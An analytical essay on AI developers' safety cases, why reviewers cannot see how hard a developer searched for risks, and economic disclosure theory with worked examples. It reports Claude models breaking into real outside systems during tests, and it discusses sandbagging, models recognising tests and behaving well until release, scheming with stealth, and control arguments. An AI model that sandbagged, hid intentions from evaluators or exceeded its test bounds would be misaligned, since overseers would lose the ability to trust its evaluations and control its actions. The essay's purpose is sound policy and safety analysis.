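# Checking AI developers' safety cases when reviewers cannot see how hard the developer looked for risks

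## What a safety case is, and what its reviewer cannot see

A safety case is a structured argument, with supporting evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Engineers in industries such as nuclear power and aviation have written safety cases for decades. Since about 2024, the companies that build the most capable AI models have begun to adopt the idea or to publish risk reports that serve much the same purpose. An outside reviewer can check the reasoning in such a document, but usually cannot check how hard the company looked for dangers before reporting that it found none. A thorough investigation and a superficial one can produce very similar documents.

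### The parts of a safety case

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into four parts. The objective is the level of safety that the developer has to show. The arguments are claims that together imply that the system meets the objective. The evidence is what supports those claims, such as test results. The scope is the conditions under which the case holds, namely the model version, the users and the safeguards. Readers should assume that the system is unsafe until the developer has persuaded them otherwise. A list of good practices is not a safety case, because it does not include the conclusion that the remaining risk is acceptable. In the paper's illustration, risk becomes unacceptable when the yearly chance of an event that kills 1,000 or more people reaches one in ten million. No test of a model can directly measure a probability that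 small, so the developer has to argue from the test results that the risk is below that threshold.

Suppose a developer wants to release a model and has to show that the model cannot break into a well-defended company network on its own. A very short safety case might look like this:

| Part | In the example |
|---|---|
| Claim (the objective) | The model cannot break into a well-defended company network without expert help. |
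| Scope | The released version, with the tools that customers get, for the next six months. |
| Argument | Such a break-in takes certain skills. A model with those skills would pass the developer's tests. This model failed them. |
| Evidence | Scores on a set of practice networks, and a report from security experts who tried to get the model to do better. |

Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, call this an inability argument: the model is safe because it could not do the harm in any realistic setting. They break it into six premises, which in plain words are these:

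1. A red team (people who play the attacker) has worked out how a user, or the model itself, could cause the harm.
2. The red team has built proxy tasks, which are stand-ins for those plans, such that a model that fails the tasks could not carry out the plans.
3. The model fails the proxy tasks even after the developer has trained it further to pass them.
4. That further training reliably brings out whatever ability the model has.
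5. The model will stay incapable for as long as it is in use, even if it learns or someone modifies it.
6. The red team is about as good at finding harmful plans as real attackers, or the model, would be.

Only premise 3 is a test result. Premise 5 is a forecast, and the other four concern the quality of the investigation, which a table of scores cannot establish. Clymer and colleagues single out premise 6 as hard to justify, because attackers may use better "scaffolding" than the red team thought of. Scaffolding is software that lets the model use tools and work through long tasks.

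They describe three other kinds of argument for stronger models: that safeguards would stop the model (control), that it would behave well although it could do harm (trustworthiness), or that credible AI advisers vouch for it (deference). All three still depend on the search. A control argument uses the same premises as an inability argument, except that the red team attacks the safeguards. In one of their examples, a trustworthiness argument can fail because evaluators put less effort into finding jailbreaks (prompts that get a model past its rules) than the model's users together will.

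Developers have already reached the limits of the inability argument. In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in an upcoming model called Astra. Eleven days later, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described OpenAI's work on stronger monitoring and containment, which could support a control argument.

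### Who writes, who reviews and who decides

In the process that Buhl and colleagues describe, the developer writes the case, an internal or external party reviews it, and a decision-maker such as a board or a regulator acts on it. A regulator may both review the case and act on it. The developer writes the case because it has the model, the data and most of the expertise.

Twelve companies had published safety policies for their most capable models by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. At three of the leading developers, the decision to release a model is mainly the company's own.

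In version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic commits to publishing a Risk Report every three to six months. Its own experts draft the report, and the chief executive and a designated officer approve it, then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body. External review is required only when a report covers a model that has crossed the company's threshold for automating AI research and the public version omits important information, though the trust can also request a review. The misalignment section of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, deals with models that might pursue aims nobody intended. It consists of eight numbered claims with the evidence for each. Claim 1 is an inability claim, that the models "are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities". Claim 7 is that Anthropic's threat modelling, its analysis of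 how harm could occur, is sufficient.

In February 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) defined a "safety case" as "an assessable argument" that the developer has reduced severe risks to an acceptable level, and said that general release would follow only if a corporate governance body approved the case. That September, the company (2025) said it conducts safety case reviews before external launches once a model reaches one of its critical capability levels. It has since issued version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which the commentary *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* criticised for still relying on internal judgment with limited external accountability.

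Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, company leaders accept or reject the advice, and a board committee oversees them. The company reports its findings in system cards, documents released with its models. In the GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI treated all three models as "High" in cybersecurity and in biological and chemical risk, and stated that none reached that level in AI self-improvement. The last statement is a one-sentence inability claim. eWeek (2026) reported in *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* that by August 2026 the company was preparing another version of the framework.

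### Why a search that finds nothing may show little

A search that finds no danger is good evidence of safety only if it would probably have found the danger had there been one. Someone who glanced into one room and someone who searched the whole house can both truthfully report that they did not find the keys, but the second report is better evidence that the keys are not in the house.

Anthropic provided an unusually clear example in 2026. Its Claude models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests that a misconfiguration had connected to the internet. In July the company searched roughly 141,000 transcripts, the records of what a model did in a test, and disclosed three incidents. Anthropic later explained that it had relied on an AI agent for the search because there were so many transcripts and it wanted to disclose quickly, and that the agent had missed a set of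 them. Staff found that set in August while assembling material for METR, and it contained a fourth incident. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude read the 9.2 million that the first pass flagged, and found no other case as severe. The second search gives much better reason than the first to believe that no serious incident was missed, entirely because of how it was done. Outsiders can compare the two searches only because Anthropic published the details.

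The safety engineers Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) also object, in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, that the literature on AI safety cases treats a system as safe because its developer "cannot find issues" with it at the point of release. They argue that an aircraft is safe to fly because engineers made careful decisions throughout its development, and that test flights without a crash are one of many pieces of evidence. They warn of "paper safety", in which the safety case becomes a rubber stamp. Their comparison helps explain why a developer's effort matters so much here, since most of the grounds for confidence must come from the search for risks when the design itself provides few.

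### Four things a reviewer may be unable to see

A safety document lists the tests that someone ran, but seldom those that nobody thought of or funded. Anthropic's pre-release audits gave no warning of misbehaviour as serious as that in the 2026 incidents. The company later found that it had never run a cybersecurity exercise that had no solution within its permitted bounds and mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality. To notice that this exercise was missing, a reviewer of the earlier documents would have had to think of it independently.

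A developer may also leave out some of its tests without making a false statement. It can run thirty tests and accurately report only the twenty-five that went well. The safety case format does little to prevent this. In the outline by Buhl and colleagues, for example, the evidence section collects the sources that support the claims. Clymer and colleagues suggest that reviewers also read a "risk case" that argues the opposite side, as in a trial. Feakins and colleagues reply that authorities such as the UK Ministry of Defence have considered and rejected risk cases.

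Weak elicitation is harder to spot, because the test appears in the document and the score is accurate. Elicitation means bringing out a model's full abilities with better prompts, tools or further training. In October 2024 Anthropic acknowledged that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as chain-of-thought prompting, which has the model reason in steps before it answers, and best-of-N, which takes the best of several attempts. The company thought the risk of having substantially underestimated its models was low, and said that an internal report had noted the gaps. As Kumari reported in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, the company also warned in its 2026 report that models may recognise a test and deliberately underperform, which researchers call sandbagging. Further training on the task is a partial remedy. Clymer and colleagues regard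 failure after supervised fine-tuning, in which the model trains on examples of the task done well, as strong evidence that the model cannot do the task, at least by the methods those examples show.

The remaining gap is objections that nobody pursued. Safety engineers use the term "defeater" for a specific reason to doubt a claim or a step in the argument. In the network example, one defeater would be that the tests did not let the model keep notes over several days, and it might succeed if it could. A diligent developer looks for defeaters and either answers them or narrows its claim, while a less diligent one stops when the argument looks complete.

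Google DeepMind's public safety case for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro is an example of a case with an unanswered objection. The company argued that a model could cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own aims only if it had both situational awareness (knowledge of what it is and where it is running) and the stealth of a top human expert, and that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked at least one of these. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), by a six-person outside team, challenges the claim that stealth is necessary. A faulty CrowdStrike update crashed 8.5 million Windows computers in 2024, and a bad software deployment cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million within 45 minutes in 2012. No one had to hide anything in either case. Both events were accidents, and the Knight Capital loss falls short of the reviewers' $1 billion threshold for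 severe harm, so neither proves that a scheming model could do the same. But they show that ordinary oversight can let a very costly change through, and the reviewers found only a short paragraph of reasoning to support the premise that a model would need stealth.

### Hidden effort and hidden findings

When a developer runs a test and does not report it, the result is a hidden finding. Somebody in the company knows the result, so an inspector with access to the company's records, or an employee willing to speak, can reveal it. Missing tests, weak elicitation and neglected objections are cases of hidden effort. Nobody, including the developer, knows what a better search would have found, so a duty to disclose cannot reveal it.

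A reviewer may also see findings that nobody else can. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave the evaluators extensive internal data, then redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (ETV Bharat, 2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder for others to check. He defended them by saying that the details were commercially sensitive and could help others to speed up. The public had to trust METR's reading of evidence it could not see, which is a different problem from not knowing whether anyone had gathered the evidence at all.

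### Three competing answers

Some argue that expert review of the documents can be enough. Writing the argument out in full exposes its gaps, as Buhl and colleagues point out, and reading it takes relatively little effort. The reviewers of Google DeepMind's case spent about four person-months on it, with little contact with the company, and still found objections to its scope and central premise. But they never saw the hazard analyses that would normally support such a case, and could not tell whether the company had used the case when deciding to release the model. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, likewise worked only from the company's internal report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Reviewing documents alone can be enough if superficial work leaves signs that an expert can recognise,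 such as vague definitions or unsupported premises, but not if a skilled writer or a capable language model can remove those signs without doing the missing work.

Others conclude that overseers must investigate for themselves or send someone who will. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had begun to give a METR team access like that of its own employees. The stated aim was to close the gap between evaluators' understanding of a company's systems and the company's own. Deep access can lead to a different judgment. METR, which had extensive non-public data, agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from the models in use in July had been low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The objections are cost,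 the shortage of qualified people, the evaluator's dependence on the developer for access, and the need for somebody to judge how hard the evaluator looked.

Another approach leaves the investigation to the developer and either makes its effort checkable or gives it an incentive to search hard. To make its effort checkable, the developer can register its tests before running them, keep logs that it cannot alter without detection, or supply an attestation, which is a formal statement by a company or by hardware that something is true. Incentives could include paying investigators who find flaws planted in a system, or penalizing the developer when a danger it missed comes to light. Checking effort helps only if what the overseer can count, such as tests, hours or computing power, is related to the chance of finding a danger. Rewards and penalties work only if a later event reveals which searches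 were good, and for the most serious risks that event may be the catastrophe itself.

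## Why an unseen investigation persuades so little: the economic theory

Since the early 1980s, economists have studied what happens when one party gathers evidence and another has to act on the report. Most had sellers, drug companies or researchers in mind. Their conclusions differ a good deal, mainly because they assume different things about what the reader can observe. A small example shows the basic problem, and changing its assumptions one at a time shows where the published results come from.

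### Two rounds of investigation

Suppose a new AI model is dangerous with probability 20%. Each round of investigation catches a real danger 60% of the time and never raises a false alarm. The overseer approves a model only if the risk is below 5%.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the risk that remains after each clean round. Of 1,000 such models, 800 are safe and 200 are dangerous. One round catches 120 of the dangerous models and misses 80. The 800 safe models also come through clean, so the risk among clean models is 80 out of 880, or 9.1%. Further rounds reduce it again:

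| Clean rounds | Dangerous models still undetected (of 200) | Remaining risk | Overseer's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 20% | Refuse |
| 1 | 80 | 9.1% | Refuse |
| 2 | 32 | 3.8% | Approve |
| 3 | 12.8 | 1.6% | Approve |

Two clean rounds should therefore win approval. Suppose approval is worth 100 to the developer and each round costs 5, with both rounds paid for in advance. The developer's model has an 83.2% chance of being found clean in both rounds, so the developer's expected gain is 83.2 minus 10, or 73.2.

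The overseer gains as well. A 5% limit implies that approving one dangerous model cancels the benefit of approving 19 safe ones. If each safe approval counts as one point, then with two rounds per model the overseer approves 800 safe models and 32 dangerous ones per 1,000, for a total of 800 − (32 × 19) = 192 points. Refusing every model would score zero, and approving every model without investigation would score minus 3,000.

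If the overseer cannot see the number of rounds, it cannot tell whether a report that the developer investigated and found nothing followed two rounds or none. If it approves based on that report, the developer does better by skipping both rounds. Skipping them saves the developer 10 in costs and avoids a 16.8% chance (84% of 20%) of a finding that blocks approval, which is worth another 16.8. The developer's expected gain rises from 73.2 to 100.

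With no penalty for harm, the developer skips the investigation. The overseer expects this, treats the clean report as if nobody had looked, puts the risk at 20% and refuses. The developer gets nothing and the overseer loses its 192 points. A developer that ran both rounds is also refused, because its report looks the same as everyone else's.

Approving only some of the clean reports does not give the developer a reason to investigate. If the overseer approved half of them at random, the expected payoff would be 31.6 for a developer that investigated and 50 for one that did not. Skipping the investigation has the higher payoff at any approval rate, because a developer that investigates spends more and is approved less often. Audits and penalties for harm can change this calculation.

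The table also probably overstates how much repeated testing helps, because a second round with the same methods will probably miss many of the dangers that the first missed. Nor does anyone know the true catch rate for a dangerous AI capability.

### Silence as bad news

The example seems to conflict with a well-known result in the economics of information. According to *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019), Grossman (1981) and Milgrom (1981) each found that a seller who can prove any true claim ends up revealing everything. Economists call this "unraveling".

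Suppose four developers each know their own model's risk and can prove it. The risks are 2%, 10%, 20% and 40%. The overseer knows these four figures but not which developer has which, and it treats a developer better if it believes that developer's risk is lower. If all four stay silent, the overseer assumes each has the average risk, 18%. The developers at 2% and 10% therefore do better by publishing their figures. The average of the other two is 30%, so the developer at 20% publishes too. Only the developer at 40% is still silent, so the overseer can infer its risk.

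This works without a law, but only if the overseer knows that every developer has a result. Otherwise, a developer might be silent because it has nothing to disclose. According to *Dynamic Disclosure with(out) Timestamps* (2026), Dye (1985) and Jung and Kwon (1988) showed that in this case a sender with bad evidence can hide among senders who have none.

Suppose that only half of all developers have tested, and that untested models have the same average risk of 18%. Developers whose tests show a risk of 2%, 10% or 20% still publish. The developer at 40% now keeps quiet, because the overseer cannot tell it apart from the many that never tested. The overseer assigns every silent developer the group's average risk of 22.4%, which is far too low for the developer at 40% and somewhat too high for the untested developers, who average 18%.

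*From Design to Disclosure* (2024) lists other known obstacles to unraveling, including the cost of disclosure and readers who fail to draw the right conclusion from silence. Unraveling seems to be incomplete in AI markets too. *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market* (2026) argues that suppliers can highlight favourable benchmarks while under-reporting limitations and safety risks. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025) found developers' own reporting weak where bad results could hurt their reputation or attract regulators. Some interviewees in that study gave more innocent reasons, such as a lack of staff and of meaningful evaluations. Both explanations may be true, and much as in Dye's case, an outsider who sees only the gap in reporting cannot tell which applies to a given company.

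Unraveling fits some kinds of evidence from AI developers better than others. Developers know how their models performed on internal evaluations, and outsiders often do not (*International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026). If a test is so standard that every serious developer must have run it, a missing score is suspicious, and this should push developers to publish. The pressure is much weaker for an open-ended search for risks, because outsiders don't know whether the search took place.

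In Dye's theory, a sender with good evidence can show it. But in the two-round example, the good news is that the developer searched properly and found nothing, which it cannot prove. *Incentives to Acquire Information under Mandatory versus Voluntary Disclosure* assumes that, under voluntary disclosure, a party can truthfully reveal what it found but cannot credibly show that it found nothing. That assumption suits a safety case better than Grossman's and Milgrom's, at least when the evidence is a search that found nothing.

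### When a duty to disclose discourages looking

Requiring companies to publish everything they find, so that they can't hide bad results, can discourage them from testing. *Quality Testing and Disclosure* (Matthews and Postlewaite, 1985) models a seller that can test its product before sale. The seller declines to test, and so has nothing to disclose, only if disclosure is mandatory.

*Hidden Testing and Selective Disclosure of Evidence* (Herresthal, 2020) explains the reasoning for a free test that gives one result. Without a duty to disclose, buyers do not believe a seller who claims not to know its product's quality, since it could have tested and hidden a bad result. The seller therefore tests, and shows the result if it is good. With a duty to disclose, buyers believe the claim, because a seller with a result would have had to disclose it. The seller can then safely choose not to test.

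The two-round example shows a similar effect. Of the 26.8 that the developer gains by skipping the investigation, 16.8 comes from avoiding a finding that would block approval. If the developer could hide such a finding, skipping would save it only the 10 that the rounds cost. A duty to disclose therefore raises the reward for not looking from 10 to 26.8. Without the duty, though, the developer would submit a clean report whatever happened, so the overseer would still have no reason to believe it.

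Polinsky and Shavell (2012), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, work out the trade-off for firms whose products may injure their buyers. A firm can pay to learn *h*, the harm it should expect from its product. Buyers know how harm varies across products in general, but not whether this firm has looked. Write π(*h*) for the firm's profit when buyers believe that the harm is *h*, and E for an average over the possible levels of harm. Under a duty to disclose, the value of looking is

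E[π(*h*)] − π(E[*h*])

This is the average profit when buyers know the harm, minus the profit when they assume that it is average. Without the duty, a firm with bad news can stay silent and earn π(*N*), the profit when buyers hear nothing. The value of looking becomes

E[max(π(*h*), π(*N*))] − π(*N*)

A firm that is free to keep quiet can disclose its findings or stay silent, whichever is more profitable, so apart from the cost of the investigation it can never lose by knowing more. Firms therefore investigate more than they would if they had to disclose what they found. Buyers then hear good news more often but never hear bad news, and either mandatory or voluntary disclosure can turn out better for society.

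Polinsky and Shavell add that if a government could fully control how much firms investigate, a duty to disclose would have no such drawback. Real testing rules are narrower. US bicycle makers, for instance, have to test their brakes for a 150-pound rider but not a heavier one. A rule that lists required AI evaluations could have the same weakness, since a developer could run every test on the list without investigating the most worrying questions.

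Other work limits how far the paradox applies. In *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, Shavell (1994) distinguishes information that makes the thing sold more valuable from information that only lets someone profit by knowing it first. He concludes that a duty to disclose is socially desirable for sellers, but that buyers may need the freedom to keep silent. *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law* qualifies this, finding that mandatory disclosure gives the best outcome if both sides know equally little before anyone investigates, but not if the owner starts out better informed. AI developers usually start out better informed, because they have watched the model through training and may have a fair idea of where a test would go badly.

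Stricter enforcement involves the same trade-off. *The Enforcement of Mandatory Disclosure Rules* (Dahm, González and Porteiro, 2017) studies a firm that risks detection and a fine if it withholds results. Tougher monitoring reduces selective reporting, but it also makes the firm search less for information, so the best policy may tolerate some selective reporting. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) describes a related effect in cyber insurance, where companies suppress the findings of incident investigations to avoid creating evidence of negligence.

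For AI, much depends on how the overseer treats ignorance. Suppose the overseer in the example approved anything below 25% risk. The developer would get approval without testing, and any test it had to report could only hurt its case. A duty to disclose would then clearly discourage looking for risks. If the overseer instead refuses untested models, as it would under the 5% limit, the developer can't get approval by staying ignorant. Overseers who adopt a disclosure duty therefore have good reason to combine it with Buhl and colleagues' default that a system is unsafe until shown otherwise.

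This default is only a partial answer, because it works against a developer that admits it did not look, and few developers admit this in a safety case. Polinsky and Shavell's theory also concerns harm to customers, who buy less when they learn of a risk. Many of the people a catastrophic AI failure would hurt are not customers, so news of that risk would reduce sales much less.

### Testing in secret until the results look good

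Besides choosing whether to look for risks, a developer can look many times and report only the results it likes. Drug companies have faced this accusation. Herresthal cites the Cochrane Review's conclusion that Roche withheld trial data to make its influenza drug Tamiflu look more effective.

Two clean records are no longer enough to meet the 5% limit if the overseer can verify the record of each clean round but the developer can still throw away any round that found a danger. A dangerous model comes through a round clean 40% of the time, so a developer that knows its model is dangerous needs two and a half rounds on average, at a cost of 12.5, for each clean record. Two records would cost it about 25, far less than the 100 that approval is worth, so it would keep testing until it had them. Every model would arrive with two clean records, and the risk would still be 20%.

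The overseer can recover some information by demanding more records, say ten. A developer whose first round finds a danger would have to spend about 125 to collect them all, so it gives up. If the first round is clean and the second finds a danger, the nine missing records would cost about 112.5, and the developer still gives up. It carries on to the end only if the first two rounds both miss the danger, which happens for 16% of dangerous models. The risk among approved models falls to 3.8%, the same as with two visible rounds, but a developer with a safe model now spends 50 on testing instead of 10.

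Felgenhauer and Schulte (2014), in *Strategic private experimentation*, analyse the general case. Someone who wants approval runs imperfect tests one after another, in secret, and can hide the bad results. With sufficiently accurate tests, enough good results still persuade the decision-maker. But if only a limited number of results can be passed on, persuasion becomes impossible once the stakes are too high. In the example, raising the value of approval from 100 to 1,000 increases the required number of clean records from ten to 82, so no developer could convince an overseer that had time to read only fifty.

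AI developers are probably close to this bad end of the range, because releasing a leading model is worth vastly more than it costs to run one more evaluation, and reviewers have limited time.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) documents secret repeated testing in AI, for marketing rather than safety. Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of AI models, let a small group of companies test several versions privately and publish only the score of the one they preferred. Meta, Google and Amazon were among those that benefited most. In a simulation, testing ten variants raised the best score by about 100 points. The researchers also entered their own variants on the real leaderboard and found that submitting several could give an advantage even when the underlying models were identical.

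*Strategic sample selection* (Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2021) compares two ways of getting a fixed number of results from a biased researcher. The researcher either collects exactly that number in public, or collects a larger sample in private and chooses which results to report. As Herresthal describes the paper, this selection can leave the decision-maker better or worse off, depending on how the results are distributed.

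In the two-round example, selection hurts the overseer. One clean round, run in public, cuts the estimated risk from 20% to 9.1%. If the developer privately runs five rounds and shows the best one, a dangerous model has a 92% chance of producing at least one clean result, and the estimated risk falls only to 18.7%. Selection can help when a safety test is so hard that dangerous models never pass and safe ones pass 30% of the time. Five private attempts then raise a safe model's chance of passing at least once to 83% and do nothing for a dangerous one, so the overseer gains from the extra attempts. Tests for dangerous capabilities mostly resemble the first example, because a capable model can easily fail to show what it can do, through bad luck or weak elicitation.

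Several theorists are more optimistic about secrecy. In *Disclosure of research results*, Henry (2009) models a biased sender who chooses how much costly research to do, which yields both good and bad results. When the reader cannot see the amount, the sender does more research to have more good results to choose from. But the reader can work out how much research was worth doing and assumes that any missing result is bad, so the sender ends up disclosing everything. The sender is worse off than if the reader could see how much research it did, but the extra research can benefit society, so a duty to disclose can do harm. Henry also identifies cases in which the sender withholds evidence, and a duty to disclose looks more attractive in those cases.

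*Bayesian persuasion with private experimentation* (Felgenhauer and Loerke, 2017) also lets the sender design each test. When testing is secret, the sender chooses a more informative test than it would if testing were public. Herresthal explains that if the test is strong enough, the reader can believe that the sender would not have kept testing after a bad result. As a result, the sender persuades less often and the reader gets better information.

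In Herresthal's theory, both the company and the regulator can gain from secret testing. They agree about clearly safe and clearly unsafe products, but between these is a range where only the company wants approval. Suppose the regulator would approve the product without further tests. If the regulator can watch the testing, the company may not test at all, because mildly bad results would make the regulator refuse an approval the company still wants. If testing is secret, the company can test, keep mildly bad results to itself, and withdraw the product if the results are very bad.

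This last theory fits some AI developers fairly well, because they need nobody's permission to release a model and would hold back one they knew to be very dangerous. It does not fit the developer in the two-round example, which is indifferent to harm and faces an overseer that refuses by default.

All of these theories also assume that the sender can hide results but cannot forge them, so every good result it shows is real evidence. Secret effort benefits the sender because it produces results to show. A verifiable score on a fixed set of tasks may come close to meeting the assumption that results cannot be forged, but a statement that experts spent some weeks looking for dangerous behaviour and saw none does not, unless someone can confirm who they were, what they tried and for how long. Henry's argument works only if the overseer also knows the developer's costs and stakes well enough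 to calculate how much testing it should have done.

### What changes when the overseer can see the test

Kamenica and Gentzkow's (2011) theory of Bayesian persuasion starts from the opposite assumption. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) sets it out in three steps. The sender and receiver begin with the same beliefs. The sender commits to a way of producing signals, such as a test, before learning anything about the case. The receiver then sees the test's design and result, updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule and acts. The sender cannot lie about the result, but it can choose a test that suits it.

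In the example, a developer free to choose any test at no cost would choose one that passes every safe model and as many dangerous ones as the overseer would tolerate, rather than the most accurate test. The best test for the developer catches slightly more than 79% of dangerous models, so about 42 of the 200 are approved. Just under 5% of approved models are then dangerous, and the developer wins approval 84% of the time. The overseer gains almost nothing compared with refusing every model, because the damage from the 42 dangerous models cancels nearly all of the 800 points it earns from safe ones.

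To be much better off, the overseer therefore needs to set a demanding standard as well as see the test. If it insists on a test that catches 95% of dangerous models, only ten pass, the risk is 1.2% and the overseer gains 610 points. The developer still wins approval 81% of the time, so it has good reason to accept. *Test Design* reaches a similar conclusion about markets in which sellers choose what information to provide. Simple pass/fail certificates tend to dominate in those markets, and a social planner could improve outcomes by raising the standard.

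If the overseer cannot see the design, even the weak version fails. A developer that had promised the 79% test would gain by replacing it with one that every model passes, so the overseer would have no reason to take a pass seriously. Some parts of an AI evaluation's design are public, such as a benchmark's name and number of tasks, but reviewers rarely see the other details that determine the catch rate, such as the effort put into elicitation. Bayesian persuasion fits an AI safety case only to the extent that someone makes those details visible and holds the developer to them.

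*Strategic Hypothesis Testing* (Hossain, Chen and Chen, 2025) shows how much a regulator can do when it sees the amount of testing. The regulator announces how strong the statistical evidence has to be. A firm that privately knows how good its product is then decides whether to apply and how large a trial to run, paying a fixed cost plus a cost per participant. Firms whose products are worse than existing ones run the smallest trial allowed if they apply, and those with bad enough products don't apply because they expect to lose money. For three categories of drugs, the paper finds that the usual 5% significance threshold fits the median revenue reasonably well.

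This kind of screening relies on trials being expensive relative to the revenue from approval, and on the regulator receiving all the data. AI evaluations often meet neither condition. The theory also assumes that the firm already knows how good its product is, but a developer that skips a safety investigation may not know whether its model is dangerous.

### Economic models written for AI

Researchers published several economic models of AI safety in 2025 and 2026. None of those below includes a developer that privately chooses how hard to look for dangers and then reports finding none.

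*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2025) comes closest to the subject because testing is central to its analysis. In its model, developers and society disagree about how risky a system is, and the regulator cannot observe what the developer believes. Taxes on expected or actual harm then fail to produce the best outcome, but a two-stage policy succeeds. The regulator either allows release or orders a trial on a stated number of users, then decides after the trial whether to allow full release. A larger trial is more likely to produce information, and any information it produces is public. Because the regulator sets the amount of testing and everyone sees the result, the developer cannot test less than it claims. The paper uses "beta testing" to cover red-teaming as well, but an overseer can count the users in a trial much more easily than it can judge how hard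 a red team tried.

Singh, Rodemann and colleagues (2026), in *Incentive Aware AI Regulations*, assume that the regulator can observe only how a system behaves on a finite sample. A provider pays a fee to enter the market and chooses a licence that ties what it can earn to that evidence. The regulator wants to offer licences under which every compliant provider expects a profit and no non-compliant one does, so that non-compliant providers choose to stay out. The paper proves that this is possible only if a technical condition holds and any random mixture of non-compliant systems also counts as non-compliant. Otherwise a provider could switch at random between two non-compliant systems and pass. A checklist that requires a system to pass each of several separate tests typically fails to meet the mixture condition. In this theory, too, the provider already knows what it is selling. The licences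 deter providers who know their systems are non-compliant, but they give providers no reason to look for unknown dangers.

Other work studies how much safety firms provide rather than how hard they look for risks. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) finds that competition among the businesses that build on an AI model generally leads its provider to invest more in safety. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models a regulator that sets minimum safety levels for a developer of general-purpose AI and for a specialist that adapts it, and shows that a weak requirement can make the final product less safe.

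Other papers treat the AI system itself as the strategic party. *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees* (2026) applies Bayesian persuasion to an AI that knows more than its user and chooses what to reveal. The UK AI Security Institute proposes similar research in its agenda *Economic Theory and Game Theory*.

*AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) examines a simple safety case for a coding assistant. The company starts with a 50% belief that the system is misaligned, and assumes that a misaligned system would write insecure code 1% of the time. If 1,000 tests turn up nothing, the odds of misalignment fall below 1 in 20,000. Kovařík and colleagues object that a system able to recognise a test could behave well until release, which would make the calculation worthless. The calculation also assumes that the company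 ran all 1,000 tests and would have noticed any insecure code. An overseer who cannot check either assumption has reason to distrust the figure even if the AI is not strategic.

The two problems can look alike from outside. In *Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments* (2026), an AI agent chooses how well to perform on an evaluation. It can score below its true capability but never above it, and a high score makes deployment less likely. The more informative the published score, the stronger the agent's incentive to underperform. A developer choosing how much elicitation to do is in much the same position, because weak elicitation lowers the score and a low score helps the model win approval.

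## Incentives that could produce effort without observing it

An overseer that can't see how many rounds of investigation a developer ran may still be able to make skipping rounds unprofitable. It could penalize the developer if harm follows, audit a few developers at random, or pay someone else to look for risks the developer missed. It could also write approval rules that deter developers who expect to fail.

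### How large a penalty would have to be

Suppose the developer in the two-round example, whose model is dangerous with probability 20%, faces an overseer who approves any clean report. Approval is worth *V* and each round costs *c*. The developer now also pays a penalty *L* if an approved model causes harm that someone traces back to the model. When the approved model is dangerous, this happens with probability *h*.

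A developer that skips both rounds always wins approval, and 20% of the time the approved model is dangerous. It can expect

*V* − 0.2*hL*

A developer that runs both rounds wins approval 83.2% of the time, and 3.2% of the time it wins approval for a dangerous model. It can expect

0.832*V* − 0.032*hL* − 2*c*

Running both rounds is therefore better than running neither if

0.168(*hL* − *V*) > 2*c*

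The 0.168 is the chance that the two rounds find a danger. When they do, the developer avoids an expected penalty of *hL* but loses an approval worth *V*. With *V* at 100 and *c* at 5, *hL* has to exceed about 160 for the two rounds to be worthwhile for the developer.

If *hL* is below *V*, the developer would release a model even if it knew the model was dangerous. Making tests cheaper does not help, because the results would not change its decision.

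The developer can also run one round and report two. The second round finds a danger only 4.8% of the time, compared with 12% for the first, because fewer dangers are left to find. The developer gains from running the second round only if *hL* exceeds about 204. Between about 142 and 204, the developer runs a single round, which leaves a risk of 9.1% and exceeds the overseer's 5% limit.

These figures are expected penalties, so the actual penalty has to be much larger. If *h* is 10%, *L* must exceed about 2,040, or more than twenty times the value of approval. If *h* is 1%, *L* must exceed about 20,400. For AI, *h* could easily be low, because a dangerous model may never encounter the user or situation that brings out the danger, and investigators may be unable to tell which company's model helped with an attack.

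### When the developer cannot pay

A company cannot lose more than it owns. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) showed that this weakens its incentive to prevent harm it could not fully pay for. Someone with $30,000 treats a possible liability of $100,000 the same as one of $30,000. An electric utility with $100 million in assets may build a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars in losses and then spend too little on making it safe. Under strict liability, where injurers pay for any harm they cause however careful they were, those with few enough assets take no care at all.

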